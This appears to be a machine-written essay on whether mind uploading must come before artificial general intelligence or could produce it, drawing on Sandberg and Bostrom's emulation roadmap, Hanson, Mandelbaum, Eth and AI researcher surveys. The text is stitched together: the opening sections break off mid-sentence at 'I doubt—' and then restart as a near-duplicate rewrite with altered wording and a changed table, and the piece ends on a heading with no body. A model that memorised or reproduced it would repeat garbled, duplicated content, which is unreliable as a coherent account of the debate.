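# Must mind uploading come before artificial general intelligence, and could it produce it?

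## What does it mean to say that uploading must come first, or that it can produce AGI?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Nobody has carried it out. It interests people who study artificial intelligence because of what a brain already does. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. A working copy of a human brain inside a computer would seem to be such a machine, and nobody would have had to design it. (Whether an AGI must also be conscious is a separate question.)

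Some people hold the necessity claim, that nobody can reach AGI, or nobody will, unless uploading comes first. Others hold the sufficiency claim, that uploading would itself give us AGI or lead to it. Each claim has several versions, which need different evidence.

### What an upload is

A whole brain emulation is usually described as a software model, built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure, that is so faithful that it behaves essentially as the original did when run on suitable hardware. This description comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The model must reproduce the brain's ability to learn as well as its behaviour. If it also keeps the memories and character of the person whose brain it was, making it is mind uploading, and the running program is an upload. The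 economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016).

Uploading has three steps. First, technicians scan the brain. They preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show single synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another). This destroys the brain. Next, software builds a model from the images by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, locating the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating how strongly each part responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body that can act in its surroundings.

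Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that researchers must also record living brains at work before the scan, because a wiring diagram doesn't provide many of the numbers that a model needs. Besides scanning, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, mentions another theoretical route, which is to replace the parts of a living brain gradually until none of the biological original is left.

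The result is an emulation, and not merely a good imitation, if it produces its outputs in the way the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom define this formally for a system whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so two runs would drift apart however good the model was. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

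A chatbot trained on somebody's diary, an example Zanichelli and colleagues use, is not an emulation in this sense. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the chatbot will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

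Engineered AI, which includes today's language models, is machine intelligence that people design or train rather than copy from an individual brain. Although language models run on "neural networks", *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. Engineered AI that borrows principles from neuroscience is called brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI. Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that its builders don't need a one-to-one match with any brain and can use their own algorithms where they don't understand how the brain does something.

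A model of a typical human brain, one that learns and behaves as people do but is nobody in particular, is hard to classify. Eth places it somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as a separate level of success, just below the emulation of an individual. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, doubts that a generic brain exists, in which case the model would have to be of a particular person. If a generic model worked and came first, it would be an AGI produced without uploading anyone. That would vindicate people who bet on brain emulation but refute the claim that a person must be uploaded first.

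### Must it come first?

On the impossibility reading, which is the strongest version of the necessity claim, nothing except an emulated brain could ever be an AGI. On the more modest ability reading, a designed AGI may be possible, but humans are not capable of designing one. On the timing reading, humans might well design one eventually, but uploading will arrive earlier.

A person can accept one of these readings without accepting another. A biologist may reject the impossibility reading because evolution produced general intelligence without copying anyone, and still think that human engineers will never do the same. An engineer who expects her profession to design an AGI by 2200, and expects the first upload by 2100, accepts the timing reading but rejects the ability reading.

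Writers on AI have drawn similar distinctions. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, separate the debate over whether machines far more intelligent than people are physically possible from the debate over whether humans can create them. Rapaport distinguishes a "logical cannot" from an "epistemic cannot", which means only that no currently known method will work. The epistemic cannot is an even weaker claim than the ability reading, since somebody may find a method next year. Arguments for the necessity claim often start from what nobody yet knows how to do, and they need a further argument to show that nobody ever will know how.

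The readings also fail under different conditions.

| What happens | Impossibility reading | Ability reading | Timing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People engineer an AGI before any upload exists | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Uploads come first; people later engineer an AGI without their help | Refuted | Refuted | Holds |
| Uploads come first and then design an AGI themselves | Refuted | Holds | Holds |
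| A century passes with neither uploads nor AGI | Not refuted | Not refuted | Undecided |

A single engineered AGI, built before the first upload, would refute all three readings. A working upload in a world with no engineered AGI would prove only the timing reading, because engineers might still succeed the following year. No number of failed attempts to engineer AGI could establish the impossibility reading, which would require a proof.

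The strict claim is much rarer in print than the conditional one. Its plainest statement comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, who write that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. They do not mean the copying of a named person. Nor do they think it can be done. Their argument goes on to say that an emulation needs a mathematical model able to predict the system's behaviour, that no such model is possible for complex systems, and that the brain is a complex system. They conclude that AGI is impossible. So the best-documented believers in the "only way" premise expect neither uploads nor AGI, and the premise gives no support by itself to a forecast that uploads are coming. Rapaport objects to the premise as well. Emulating a brain may be one way to reach human-level intelligence,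 he replies, but whether the brain's neural structure is essential to it "needs to be argued for". (Landgrebe and Smith say that they consider and reject the alternatives later in their book.)

Writers who favour emulation usually make a weaker claim than that uploading must come first. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argues that if AI turns out to be hard to design, uploads may well arrive before it. In his blog post *How Good 99% Brains?*, he says he is "not very optimistic" about human-level AI arriving before brain emulations. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, reports that people have proposed emulation as the "most promising avenue" to human-level AI, which implies that there are others. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

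*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026), a memo on the web forum LessWrong, disputes this forecast. It predicts AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and gives human emulation little chance of arriving by then. Its author suspects that AGI will come first and that emulation will take at least another year or so after that, even with superintelligent help.

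### Or ought it to come first?

Some people who say "uploads first" are stating a preference. Eth, for example, thinks an upload would bring human values such as compassion with it, whereas the designers of an engineered AGI would have to work out how to specify them. He also thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, and that the untidiness of the brain would slow an upload's attempts to make itself rapidly more intelligent. He expects engineered AGI to follow anyway, and would prefer that carefully chosen uploads, who could think faster than biological people, design it.

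Eth reports several serious objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that engineered AGI will eventually be more powerful than uploads, so a world that gets uploads first must go through two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. Uploading research could also produce brain-inspired AGI before it achieves uploading, and Bostrom and Eth both consider brain-inspired AGI less safe than either uploads or engineered AGI. Eth therefore thinks speeding up emulation is good only if it does not make brain-inspired AGI more likely to come first. He also concedes that markets might select uploads more for profitability than for ethics.

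A person can want uploads to come first without expecting them to. A campaigner can ask for money precisely because she expects engineered AI to arrive first. If it does, she will be disappointed, but that won't show she was wrong to want uploads first. It would count against her view if, say, the first uploads proved unstable or cruel.

### Can it produce AGI?

The simplest version of the sufficiency claim is that an upload already is an AGI. Eth classifies it as one. On the definition of AGI given above he is right, provided that the copy is good enough: a program that can do everything an ordinary adult's mind can do has the full human range. Barrett and Baum, on the other hand, list mind uploading among the ways to enhance human beings so that they can keep up with AI, which makes an upload sound more like a person on new hardware. I doubt—

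## What does it mean to say that uploading must come first, or that it can produce AGI?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for copying a particular person's mind into a computer. Nobody has carried it out. It interests people who study artificial intelligence because of what a brain already does. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. A working copy of a human brain inside a computer would seem to be such a machine, and nobody would have had to design it. (Whether an AGI must also be conscious is a separate question.)

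Some people hold the necessity claim, that nobody can reach AGI, or nobody will, unless uploading comes first. Others hold the sufficiency claim, that uploading, once achieved, would itself give us AGI or lead to it. Each claim has several versions, which need different evidence.

### What an upload is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the usual description. A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain, built from a detailed scan of its structure and so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves essentially as the original did. It must also reproduce the brain's ability to learn. If the model also keeps the memories and character of the person whose brain it was, then making it is mind uploading, and the running program is an upload. The economist Robin Hanson calls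 it an "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016).

Uploading has three steps. First, technicians chemically preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope, in enough detail to show single synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another). This scan destroys the brain. Second, software turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, locating the synapses, sorting the cells into types and estimating how strongly each part responds to its inputs. Third, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body with an environment to act in. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that uploading requires understanding only how the brain's small parts behave and connect, not how the whole brain produces intelligence, though some broader understanding helps in deciding which data to collect.

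Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that researchers must also record activity in living brains before the scan, because a wiring diagram doesn't provide many of the numbers that a model needs. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) mentions another theoretical route alongside scanning, which is to replace the parts of a living brain gradually until none of the biological original is left.

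The result is an emulation, and not merely a good imitation, because it produces its outputs in the way the brain did. Sandberg and Bostrom define this formally for a system whose state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for input I, and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so two runs would drift apart however good the model was. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

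Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a chatbot trained on somebody's diary, which would not count as an emulation. The chatbot may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the chatbot will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

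Engineered AI is machine intelligence that people design or train rather than copy from an individual brain. Today's language models are an example. They run on "neural networks", but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains. Engineered AI that borrows principles from neuroscience is called brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that builders of neuromorphic AI do not need to match any brain one-to-one. Where they do not understand how the brain does something, they can use their own algorithm.

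A model of a typical human brain, one that learns and behaves as people do but is nobody in particular, is hard to classify. Eth places it somewhere between brain-inspired AI and emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as a separate level of success, just below the emulation of an individual. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, doubts that there is any such thing as a generic brain, so the model would have to be of someone. If a generic model worked and came first, it would be an AGI made without uploading anyone. That would support people who bet on brain emulation, but contradict anyone who had insisted on uploading a person.

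### Must it come first?

The strongest version of the necessity claim is the impossibility reading, that nothing except an emulated brain could ever be an AGI, no matter who tried to build one or how long they had. On the more modest ability reading, a designed general intelligence may be possible, but humans are unable to design one. On the timing reading, humans might well design one eventually, but uploading will arrive first.

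A person can accept one of these readings and reject another. A biologist may reject the impossibility reading because evolution produced general intelligence without copying anybody, and still think that human engineers will never do the same. An engineer who expects the first upload by 2100, and expects her profession to design an AGI by 2200, accepts the timing reading but rejects the ability reading.

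Writers on AI have drawn similar distinctions. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) separate the debate over whether machines far more intelligent than people are physically possible from the debate over whether humans are capable of creating them. Rapaport distinguishes a "logical cannot" from an "epistemic cannot", which means only that no currently known method will work. The epistemic claim is weaker even than the ability reading, since somebody may find a method next year. Concluding that nobody ever will takes a further argument.

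The readings also fail under different conditions.

| What happens | Impossibility reading | Ability reading | Timing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People engineer an AGI before any upload exists | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Uploads come first; people later engineer an AGI without their help | Refuted | Refuted | Confirmed |
| Uploads come first and then design an AGI themselves | Refuted | Not refuted | Confirmed |
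| A century passes with neither uploads nor AGI | Not refuted | Not refuted | Undecided |

Evidence in favour is harder to find. A working upload in a world without engineered AGI would prove the timing reading but not the other two, because engineers might still build AGI the following year. Establishing the impossibility reading would take a proof, since no number of failed attempts to engineer AGI would be enough.

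The strict claim is much rarer in print than the conditional one. Its plainest statement comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, who write that the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. They do not mean the copying of a named person. Nor do they think that anyone can do it. Their argument goes on to say that an emulation needs a mathematical model able to predict the system's behaviour, that no such model is possible for complex systems, and that the brain is a complex system. They conclude that AGI is impossible. So these two believers in the "only way" premise expect neither uploads nor AGI, and the premise gives no support by itself to a forecast that uploads are coming. Rapaport objects to the premise as well. Emulating a brain may be one way to reach human-level intelligence,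 he replies, but whether the brain's neural structure is essential to it "needs to be argued for". (Landgrebe and Smith say that they consider and reject the alternatives later in their book.)

Writers who favour emulation usually make a weaker claim than that it must come first. Hanson (1994) argues in *If Uploads Come First* that uploads may well arrive before AI if AI turns out to be hard to design. In his blog post *How Good 99% Brains?*, he says he is "not very optimistic" about human-level AI arriving before brain emulations. Mandelbaum (2022) reports in *Everything and More* that people have proposed emulation as the "most promising avenue" to human-level AI, which implies that there are others. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation.

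*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026), a memo on the web forum LessWrong, predicts instead that AGI will come first. It forecasts AGI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and gives little chance of a human emulation by then. It predicts that emulation will take at least another year or so after AGI, even with superintelligent help.

### Or ought it to come first?

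Some people who say "uploads first", such as Eth, are stating a preference. Eth thinks an upload would already have human values such as compassion, whereas the designers of an engineered AGI would have to work out how to specify them. He also thinks psychologists and psychiatrists could screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, and that the untidiness of the brain would slow any attempt by an upload to make itself rapidly more intelligent. He expects engineered AGI to follow anyway, and would rather have carefully chosen uploads design it because they could think faster than biological people.

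Eth reports several serious objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that engineered AGI will eventually be more powerful than uploads, so a world that gets uploads first must go through two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one. Research meant for uploading could also produce brain-inspired AGI along the way, which Bostrom and Eth both consider less safe than either uploads or engineered AGI. Eth therefore holds that speeding up emulation is good only if it does not make brain-inspired AGI more likely to come first. He also concedes that markets might select uploads more for profit than for ethics.

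None of this is evidence about which technology will arrive first. A campaigner can want uploads first and ask for money precisely because she expects engineered AI to arrive before them. If it does, she will be disappointed, but her view that uploads should come first won't have been refuted. Evidence that the first uploads were unstable or cruel, for example, would count against it.

### Can it produce AGI?

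The simplest version of the sufficiency claim is that an upload already is an AGI, and Eth classifies it as one. He is right under the definition above if the copy is good enough, because a program that can do everything an ordinary adult's mind can do has the full human range of abilities. Barrett and Baum instead list mind uploading among the ways to enhance human beings so that they can keep up with AI, which makes an upload sound more like a person on new hardware. This disagreement is largely about the meaning of "artificial", so no experiment will settle it.

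An experiment could show whether an emulation can do human work. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion is that it can perform all the tasks of some normally human job, which they treat separately from whether it is conscious and whether it is the same person. Learning is the likely obstacle. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* reports that most demonstrations so far hold the connections between neurons fixed. They therefore leave out plasticity, the changes in those connections that let a brain learn and remember. A human emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories and so would not be an AGI.

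The claim that uploads would design an AGI is different from the claim that an upload would be one. An uploaded contract lawyer has the full range of human abilities, so she may well count as an AGI, but she knows no more about designing minds than she did before, and neither would a thousand copies of her. Someone else may refuse to call any upload artificial and still expect a team of uploaded AI researchers, running perhaps a thousand times faster than biological people (an estimate Eth takes from Hanson), to design an AGI. This claim is incompatible with the impossibility reading, because if only an emulated brain can be an AGI, uploads cannot design one either. It fits the ability reading well, since a design problem that is too hard for us could be solved by our faster copies.

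Finally, people may mean that new minds could arise from uploads through copying, alteration or combination. Hanson compares an upload considering making a copy to a parent considering having a child. The two minds are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differ. Someone who accepts that the original upload is an AGI can still deny that copying it adds a new mind, arguing that the same person is now running twice. It is also possible to regard the copies as new people once they diverge, yet doubt that any number of them could design a mind. If the upload already counts as an AGI, new minds made from it only add to the number of AGIs. The claim matters more to those who see an upload as a relocated human being, because a descendant altered often enough might at some point stop being a copy of anyone.

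## Why might copying a brain be easier than designing a mind?

Most of the case for expecting uploads first goes back to Robin Hanson's essay *If Uploads Come First*, published in the magazine Extropy (1994). Hanson argues that designing an intelligent system from scratch may be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. But the human brain already works, and engineers could copy it part by part without understanding how the whole thing thinks. He also expects computers to keep improving because people want them for other purposes, a point Sandberg and Bostrom later extended to some of the scanning technology. So uploads may well arrive while AI designers are still stuck.

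Hanson also argues that investors would pay to copy brains. If nobody can design human-level AI, human workers stay valuable however good their tools become, and a worker who could be copied at will would be worth a great deal of money.

### Is designing a mind that hard?

Hanson asks what if AI turns out to be about as hard as understanding the brain, one of the most complex systems known. He supports this premise by observing that programmers could now get far more out of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was new, so software evidently lags behind what the hardware allows. He expects software to lag in the same way when computers match the brain's raw power. In a note, he suggests that the machines of 1994 might already have been good enough for a slow AI that had little to do with the physical world, such as a contract lawyer.

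The observation shows that software lags, but not by how much, and a lag of ten years would give Hanson's argument little support. In a later talk, included in Hope English's *What Would Happen If We Upload Our Brains to Computers*, he said that at past rates of progress it may take centuries of accumulating better software to get robots as smart as people. He doubted that grand new theories of intelligence would shorten the wait. His extrapolation fails if the rate changes, and the much shorter forecast in *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* implies that it has changed a lot.

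The existence of working brains favors copying over designing less than it seems to, because it encourages designers too. It proves that matter can do what brains do, which, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, leaves only the question of whether people can build suitable hardware cheaply enough. They also argue that emulation has a well-defined goal, whereas nobody has a clear measure of how far AI is from success. That makes emulation easier to plan but doesn't bring it any closer.

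### Running old software on a new machine

Suppose a firm depends on a payroll program written for a computer that nobody makes any more. Its programmers could watch what the program does, guess at the rules and write a new one. Or they could write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer respond to every instruction as the old one did, and run the payroll program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, they would need to know the old machine's instructions thoroughly, but nothing about payroll.

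Hanson compares uploading to running an old program on an emulator. The brain's cells are like the old machine, and the connections and settings that a scan would record are like the program. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him how engineers could emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that explanation isn't all or nothing. People only partly understand muscle, blood and skin, yet they have built working replacements for many of the body's systems. For an upload, he said, it is enough to understand how each type of cell processes signals.

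In one respect, the comparison with a chip makes the brain look too easy to copy. A chip's designers chose and documented a finite list of instructions and kept the program separate from the circuits, so any circuit that follows the list can run the program. Nobody designed the brain with such a boundary, and researchers would have to find out whether it has one. A contributor to a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, adds that the brain's many parts may not all be written in the same "language", in which case engineers would have to write several emulators. That seems like more work but not impossible, since Hanson already asks for a separate model of each kind of cell.

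Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, objected by asking for a single historical case in which someone had first reproduced a useful biological effect by copying its low-level parts, without understanding the principle behind it. He pointed out that cars don't copy the biochemistry of horses, nor sonar that of bats. Hanson (2007), in *Re: What best evidence for fast AI?*, conceded that he knew of no important case and that this "should give us pause", but he doubted that anyone had ever wanted to reproduce the input-output behaviour of complex biological software before. He said people often copy such behaviour without understanding it when the source isn't alive, as when they port software, record music, or reverse-engineer devices whose design they don't fully grasp.

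This is a fair reply about cars, whose makers wanted transport and had no need to reproduce the inside of a horse. But Hanson's examples are much easier to copy than a brain. A recording repeats one performance and can't respond to anything. Ported software responds to new inputs, but it is written in a language people created. So the historical record doesn't support copying, and it counts somewhat against expecting a copy to come before a design.

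### The roadmap of 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom turned Hanson's idea into something engineers could work on. Their roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They adopted the writer Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing a technology that doesn't exist yet should list its untested assumptions and design experiments to test them.

The most important assumption here is scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the fine detail beneath it. For example, physicists can predict how a laser's patterns of light grow and decay without following individual atoms, but nobody can predict the large movements of a turbulent fluid, which lacks scale separation, without simulating the small ones. Emulation requires the brain to have this property at some level above the atom. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if it doesn't.

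Hanson argued in 1994 that a good enough model of each small unit of the brain should exist, because physics and biochemistry are finite and local and because brain states are stable against small disturbances. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious, citing experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so a small disturbance can sometimes grow into a difference in behaviour.

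*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail at which a model might work and estimates the computing resources a human brain would need at most of them. In an informal poll at the workshop, most people expected the right level to be between spiking neurons and the metabolome (the brain's small molecules and their concentrations). Two thought a coarser model might be enough. Two others thought early emulations, at least, might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes.

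| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Earliest year, supercomputer trend | Earliest year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | The firing of each neuron and the state of each connection | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
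| Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048 | 2093 |
| Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111 | 2201 |

The years are when enough processing power would be affordable, assuming that memory and scanning keep up. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments and assume about 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps a second, which makes about 10^22 operations a second.

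The dates are less certain than they look. The same multiplication for spiking neurons gives 10^19, ten times the figure in the table, and correcting it would add about four years on the supercomputer trend. Sandberg and Bostrom also give the dates for a budget of $1 million, but their supercomputer column starts from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million. A project with $1 million would have to wait about seven more years. These corrections are small compared with the uncertainty about the level of detail, which can move the date by decades.

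Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain's electrophysiology is detailed enough. Their estimate relies on the faster of two trends, and the slower one gives 2068. Sandberg later built a Monte Carlo model, which runs a forecast many times with randomly varied assumptions. According to Mandelbaum, Sandberg put the chance of emulation by 2064 at 50%.

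The roadmap also proposes starting with small invertebrates, then moving through mice and larger mammals to people. One proposed test is to train an animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still gives the trained response. If it didn't, researchers would know that the scan or the model was missing something, long before anyone tried the procedure on a person.

### Will the tools arrive anyway?

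Computer makers have reasons to improve their machines that have nothing to do with brains. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect their funding to be smaller and less steady. They also identify several tasks that hardly anyone needs done on a large scale except people trying to emulate brains, such as handling many tissue blocks, scanning very large volumes and working out how a cell behaves from a picture of it. They consider progress on these tasks the hardest to forecast, because few researchers work on them and there is little reason to do so apart from emulation.

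The premise is true of computing, partly true of microscopy and doubtful for several steps that no emulation project can skip. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reaches a similar view, that human-scale emulation in our lifetime would take a concerted effort to industrialise neuroscience, which is now done in scattered academic laboratories. The field has still advanced despite weak incentives. Zanichelli and colleagues find substantial progress in recording, mapping and emulation since 2008.

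The profits that Hanson describes might provide the missing incentive, but perhaps not when it would help most. Sandberg and Bostrom expect large investors to wait for solid demonstrations, and by then the basic problems may already be solved. They add that money can quickly buy more microscopes and computers but does much less to speed up the understanding of neurons.

Better computers also help people who are trying to design AI, and may help them sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec of the computing needed to do the brain's work without emulating it. He compared the retina with image-processing programs that do a similar job, scaled up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10^14 instructions a second. An emulation at the level of electrophysiology needs about 100 million times as much. On the roadmap's fastest trend, computing power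 per dollar rises tenfold every 3.7 years. At that rate, if Moravec is roughly right, designers would have adequate hardware about thirty years before anyone could run such an upload at the same cost. Uploads would come first only if the designers failed for all of those thirty years.

### The brain's chemistry

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that anyone could copy a mind while knowing as little about the brain as Hanson supposes. He argues in *Everything and More* that a connectome, the wiring map of a brain, would not be enough. A connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person sleepy, calm or excited, probably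 without changing the wiring.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two positions open. One is that our particular biology is essential to consciousness, in which case a software copy would have none. The other is that consciousness still depends on function, but at a level below the neuron, perhaps far below. Engineers would then have to know and record more about the brain, and emulation would lose the advantage that made it attractive. If they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, he thinks the project would be hopeless even in the medium to long term.

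Much of this applies to a cruder kind of emulation than the one Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom propose. The roadmap's electrophysiology level already includes the effects of modulators, and its metabolome level includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. Hanson warned in Extropy that models that got the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He also asked, when speaking to Horgan, for scans with enough chemical as well as spatial resolution.

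Mandelbaum's evidence does imply that emulation needs more computing power. Emulating a brain at the level of its metabolome rather than its spiking neurons takes ten million times as much, which delays the date in Sandberg and Bostrom's table by 25 years on the supercomputer trend and by 45 years on the other trend.

Mandelbaum is less convincing when he says that engineers would need more knowledge at lower levels. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that they would need less understanding, because scientists know basic mechanics well, while what a region of the brain computes is probably very complicated. The amount of data grows at lower levels, but most of it is simple, such as the types and positions of molecules. This data is hard to collect because electron microscopy, the only method they found with high enough resolution, reveals little about a cell's chemical state. Emulators must therefore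 either infer the chemistry from the shapes of cells or invent another way to scan. Mandelbaum's objection is most serious here, and it concerns scanning more than theory.

Mandelbaum also argues from motivation. He says that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so uploads without feelings might have no desires, and then perhaps no beliefs either. They would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. Hanson says instead, in the interview with Horgan, that uploads would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. If a model captures how dopamine affects the firing of neurons, the upload will start work when the person would have, whether or not it feels anything. If the model leaves dopamine out, the upload may well sit idle because the copy is inaccurate. So if the question is only whether an upload could do human work, the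 argument from motivation reduces to whether the model captures the brain's chemistry.

In *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap* (2010), Clow goes further down the table than Mandelbaum's evidence requires. He argues that an emulation probably has to track the shapes of important proteins, because proteins do much of a cell's work and their function changes with their shape. His example is prion disease, in which a brain protein switches to a harmful form. This shows that misshapen proteins can ruin a brain, but a model of a healthy brain might still work without tracking protein shapes.

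A comment in the LessWrong discussion *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation* compares brain emulation to artificial hearts, which keep people alive without duplicating a single muscle cell. But we know that a heart's job is to pump blood, and nobody can yet specify a neuron's job so completely. Sandberg and Bostrom propose modelling the same small piece of brain at several levels of detail to find out how much they can leave out before its behaviour changes.

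### What follows about the order

An upload needs an adequate scan, adequate models of the brain's parts and an adequate computer, so the slowest of these sets its date. Uploads come before designed AGI only if

T(design) > max[T(scan), T(models), T(computer)],

where each T is the year in which people first succeed at that task. Hanson's premise that AI is hard makes the left side larger. Mandelbaum's and Clow's objections make the right side larger. A person could agree with Hanson that designing a mind is extremely hard and still expect designers to win, because she thinks that recording the chemistry of a whole brain is harder still. The two sides may not be independent, either, since what scientists learn about neurons on the way to an upload might help somebody design an AI.

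Nothing in the argument makes T(design) infinite. To conclude that people can never design a mind, Hanson would need a premise about the limits of human designers, and he doesn't offer one. He expects that human-level AI may eventually be achieved at a competitive cost, which is one way the era of uploads could end. In a note to the Extropy essay, he advises readers to prepare for AI arriving before uploads the same way they would prepare for uploads, by diversifying their assets and saving more.

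*The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book, explores what would happen if uploads arrived within roughly the next century, before anyone had built AGI by other means. He told Horgan that the scenario might not happen, but that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserved a book. In the book, he expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 5% of future situations, or at least 30% if his key assumptions held.

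Hanson later raised the 5% to 80%, in his blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. The new estimate depends much less on uploads arriving first than his 1994 argument did. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will suddenly invent an AGI that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. He expects artificial software to take over mental work gradually, leaving plenty of jobs for uploads, and he thinks the book would remain relevant even if uploads earned only 10% of the world's income. On this view, uploads could arrive after machines had taken most human jobs and still win some of them back.

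### What AI researchers thought

The premise that AI is hard was once common among AI researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll taken at a 2006 conference, where 41% of 123 respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said that it would take more than fifty years. Fewer respondents, 14% of 110, said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

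AI researchers disagreed about whether copying brains was a promising approach. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed them on which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches from a list. None of the 29 respondents from a group of the 100 most-cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, while 46% of the 72 respondents from AGI conferences did. Across all 170 respondents, 29% chose it, the same share as chose evolutionary algorithms and fewer than chose artificial neural networks (40%) or cognitive science (48%).

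Neither group is a neutral sample. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences, and Bostrom was a co-author of the roadmap, so the people who came may have been unusually open to emulation. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors answered. Even if those 29 were typical, the fact that none of them chose emulation would be compatible with up to about a tenth of such researchers favouring it. The question was also about which approaches would contribute, not which would come first, so a respondent who ticked emulation might still have expected engineered AI to arrive earlier.

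## Would the science behind uploading yield AI before the first upload?

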